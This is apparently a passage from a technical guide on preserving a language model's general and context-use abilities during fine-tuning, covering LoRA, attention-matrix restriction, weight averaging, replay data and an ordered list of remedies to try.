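LoRA changes a weight matrix of the parent model by adding the product of two thin matrices, which limits the rank of the change. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), LoRA usually preserves more outside the trained domain than full fine-tuning does, but learns less within it. Full fine-tuning made changes of 10 to 100 times higher rank, meaning that they used many more independent directions than LoRA allows. In the RL runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the embedding and output layers unchanged. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate, so a poor LoRA result may only mean that the rate was wrong.

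There is little evidence from context-sensitive tests on whether LoRA preserves capabilities better than full fine-tuning. *Mellow* (2025) describes a small model fine-tuned to answer questions about sound. The LoRA version could still say who the president of the United States was, and the fully tuned version couldn't. This suggests LoRA may help with requests outside the trained task, though the evidence is only a few examples. The evidence on context reliance is discouraging, since Goyal and colleagues found that context reliance rose and then fell with LoRA, as it did with full fine-tuning.

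Which attention matrices to train depends on the goal. Training only the query and key matrices helped a model follow a passage that contradicted its memory on one of three test sets. Training only the value matrix did more to protect learning from worked examples, at least in theory. It also may not reduce performance much on the trained task, since Lee, Sohn and Lee cite an early LoRA experiment on database queries in which adapting only the value matrix worked about as well as adapting all of them. A developer who needs both abilities has to test both restrictions.

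### Averaging the weights with the parent's

After fine-tuning, a developer can mix the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = (1 − λ) × parent + λ × fine-tuned

Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the parent. For LoRA, the formula reduces to W + λAB, so the developer only has to scale down the adapter. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) used this method to recover instruction-following in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost it while learning to interpret animal sounds. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) found that the method also reduced the loss of safety behaviour while keeping performance on the new task, with no extra data.

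Both results concern abilities that the parent had and narrow SFT weakened, as here. However, neither experiment measured learning from examples or conflicts with memory, and *Model Merging* (2026) describes this use of averaging as common but less systematically studied. The mixture may also be worse than the fine-tuned model at the new task, so each value of λ needs testing on both that task and the context-sensitive abilities.

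### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes examples of older behaviour into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why SFT may need it, using a simplified model whose output is a blend of old and new behaviour. With new data alone, the SFT loss is lowest when none of the output is old behaviour. If 10% of the samples show the old behaviour, the loss is lowest when old behaviour makes up 10% of the output. These percentages will not apply to a real model, which can tell tasks apart from their prompts, but the loss still rewards old behaviour only if the data contain it.

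In *Forgetting in Language Models*, replay also made high learning rates safer, which shortened training. But finding the right amount of replay takes a lot of compute. *Finetune Once* (2025) describes mixing in general data as the best way to balance general and specialised performance, but notes that the ratio depends on the domain. Testing five ratios, from one to five parts of general data for each part of new data, means processing 20 times as much data as the new dataset contains.

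The choice of replayed examples probably matters more than their number. A small set of matched examples reduced over-refusal far more than a large general set did. To protect the model's use of context, developers should replay examples that require the model to use it. These should include unfamiliar documents, new labelling rules, descriptions of particular people, and requests that the model should recognise as out of place.

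### An order of trial

Each of the following changes takes more resources than the one before. A developer can stop at the first one that keeps the model within the limits set before training, provided the model still does its new task well enough.

1. **Average the weights.** Try λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, or scale the LoRA adapter. This takes only test runs. Earlier checkpoints from the same run are equally cheap to test.
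2. **Lower the learning rate.** Repeat the run at a third and a tenth of the original rate, and compare checkpoints that do equally well on the new task. Otherwise a model may seem to forget less only because it has learned less.
3. **Restrict the weights.** Try LoRA with its own range of learning rates, then only some of the attention matrices.
4. **Replay examples that need context.** This takes new data and several runs to find the proportion.
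5. **Train on the model's own correct answers.** Generate them again at the start of each pass. The task needs a reliable way to check answers, and the model must already get some of them right.
6. **Use RL.** It needs the same checker and far more generation. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question.

A team that cannot retrain the model can have the parent write the final answer from the fine-tuned model's draft, but this requires a second pass on every query. The second model doesn't have to be the parent. Tang and colleagues gave a small nutrition model's answers to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its average error fell from 17.4 to 14.1, lower than either model's alone.
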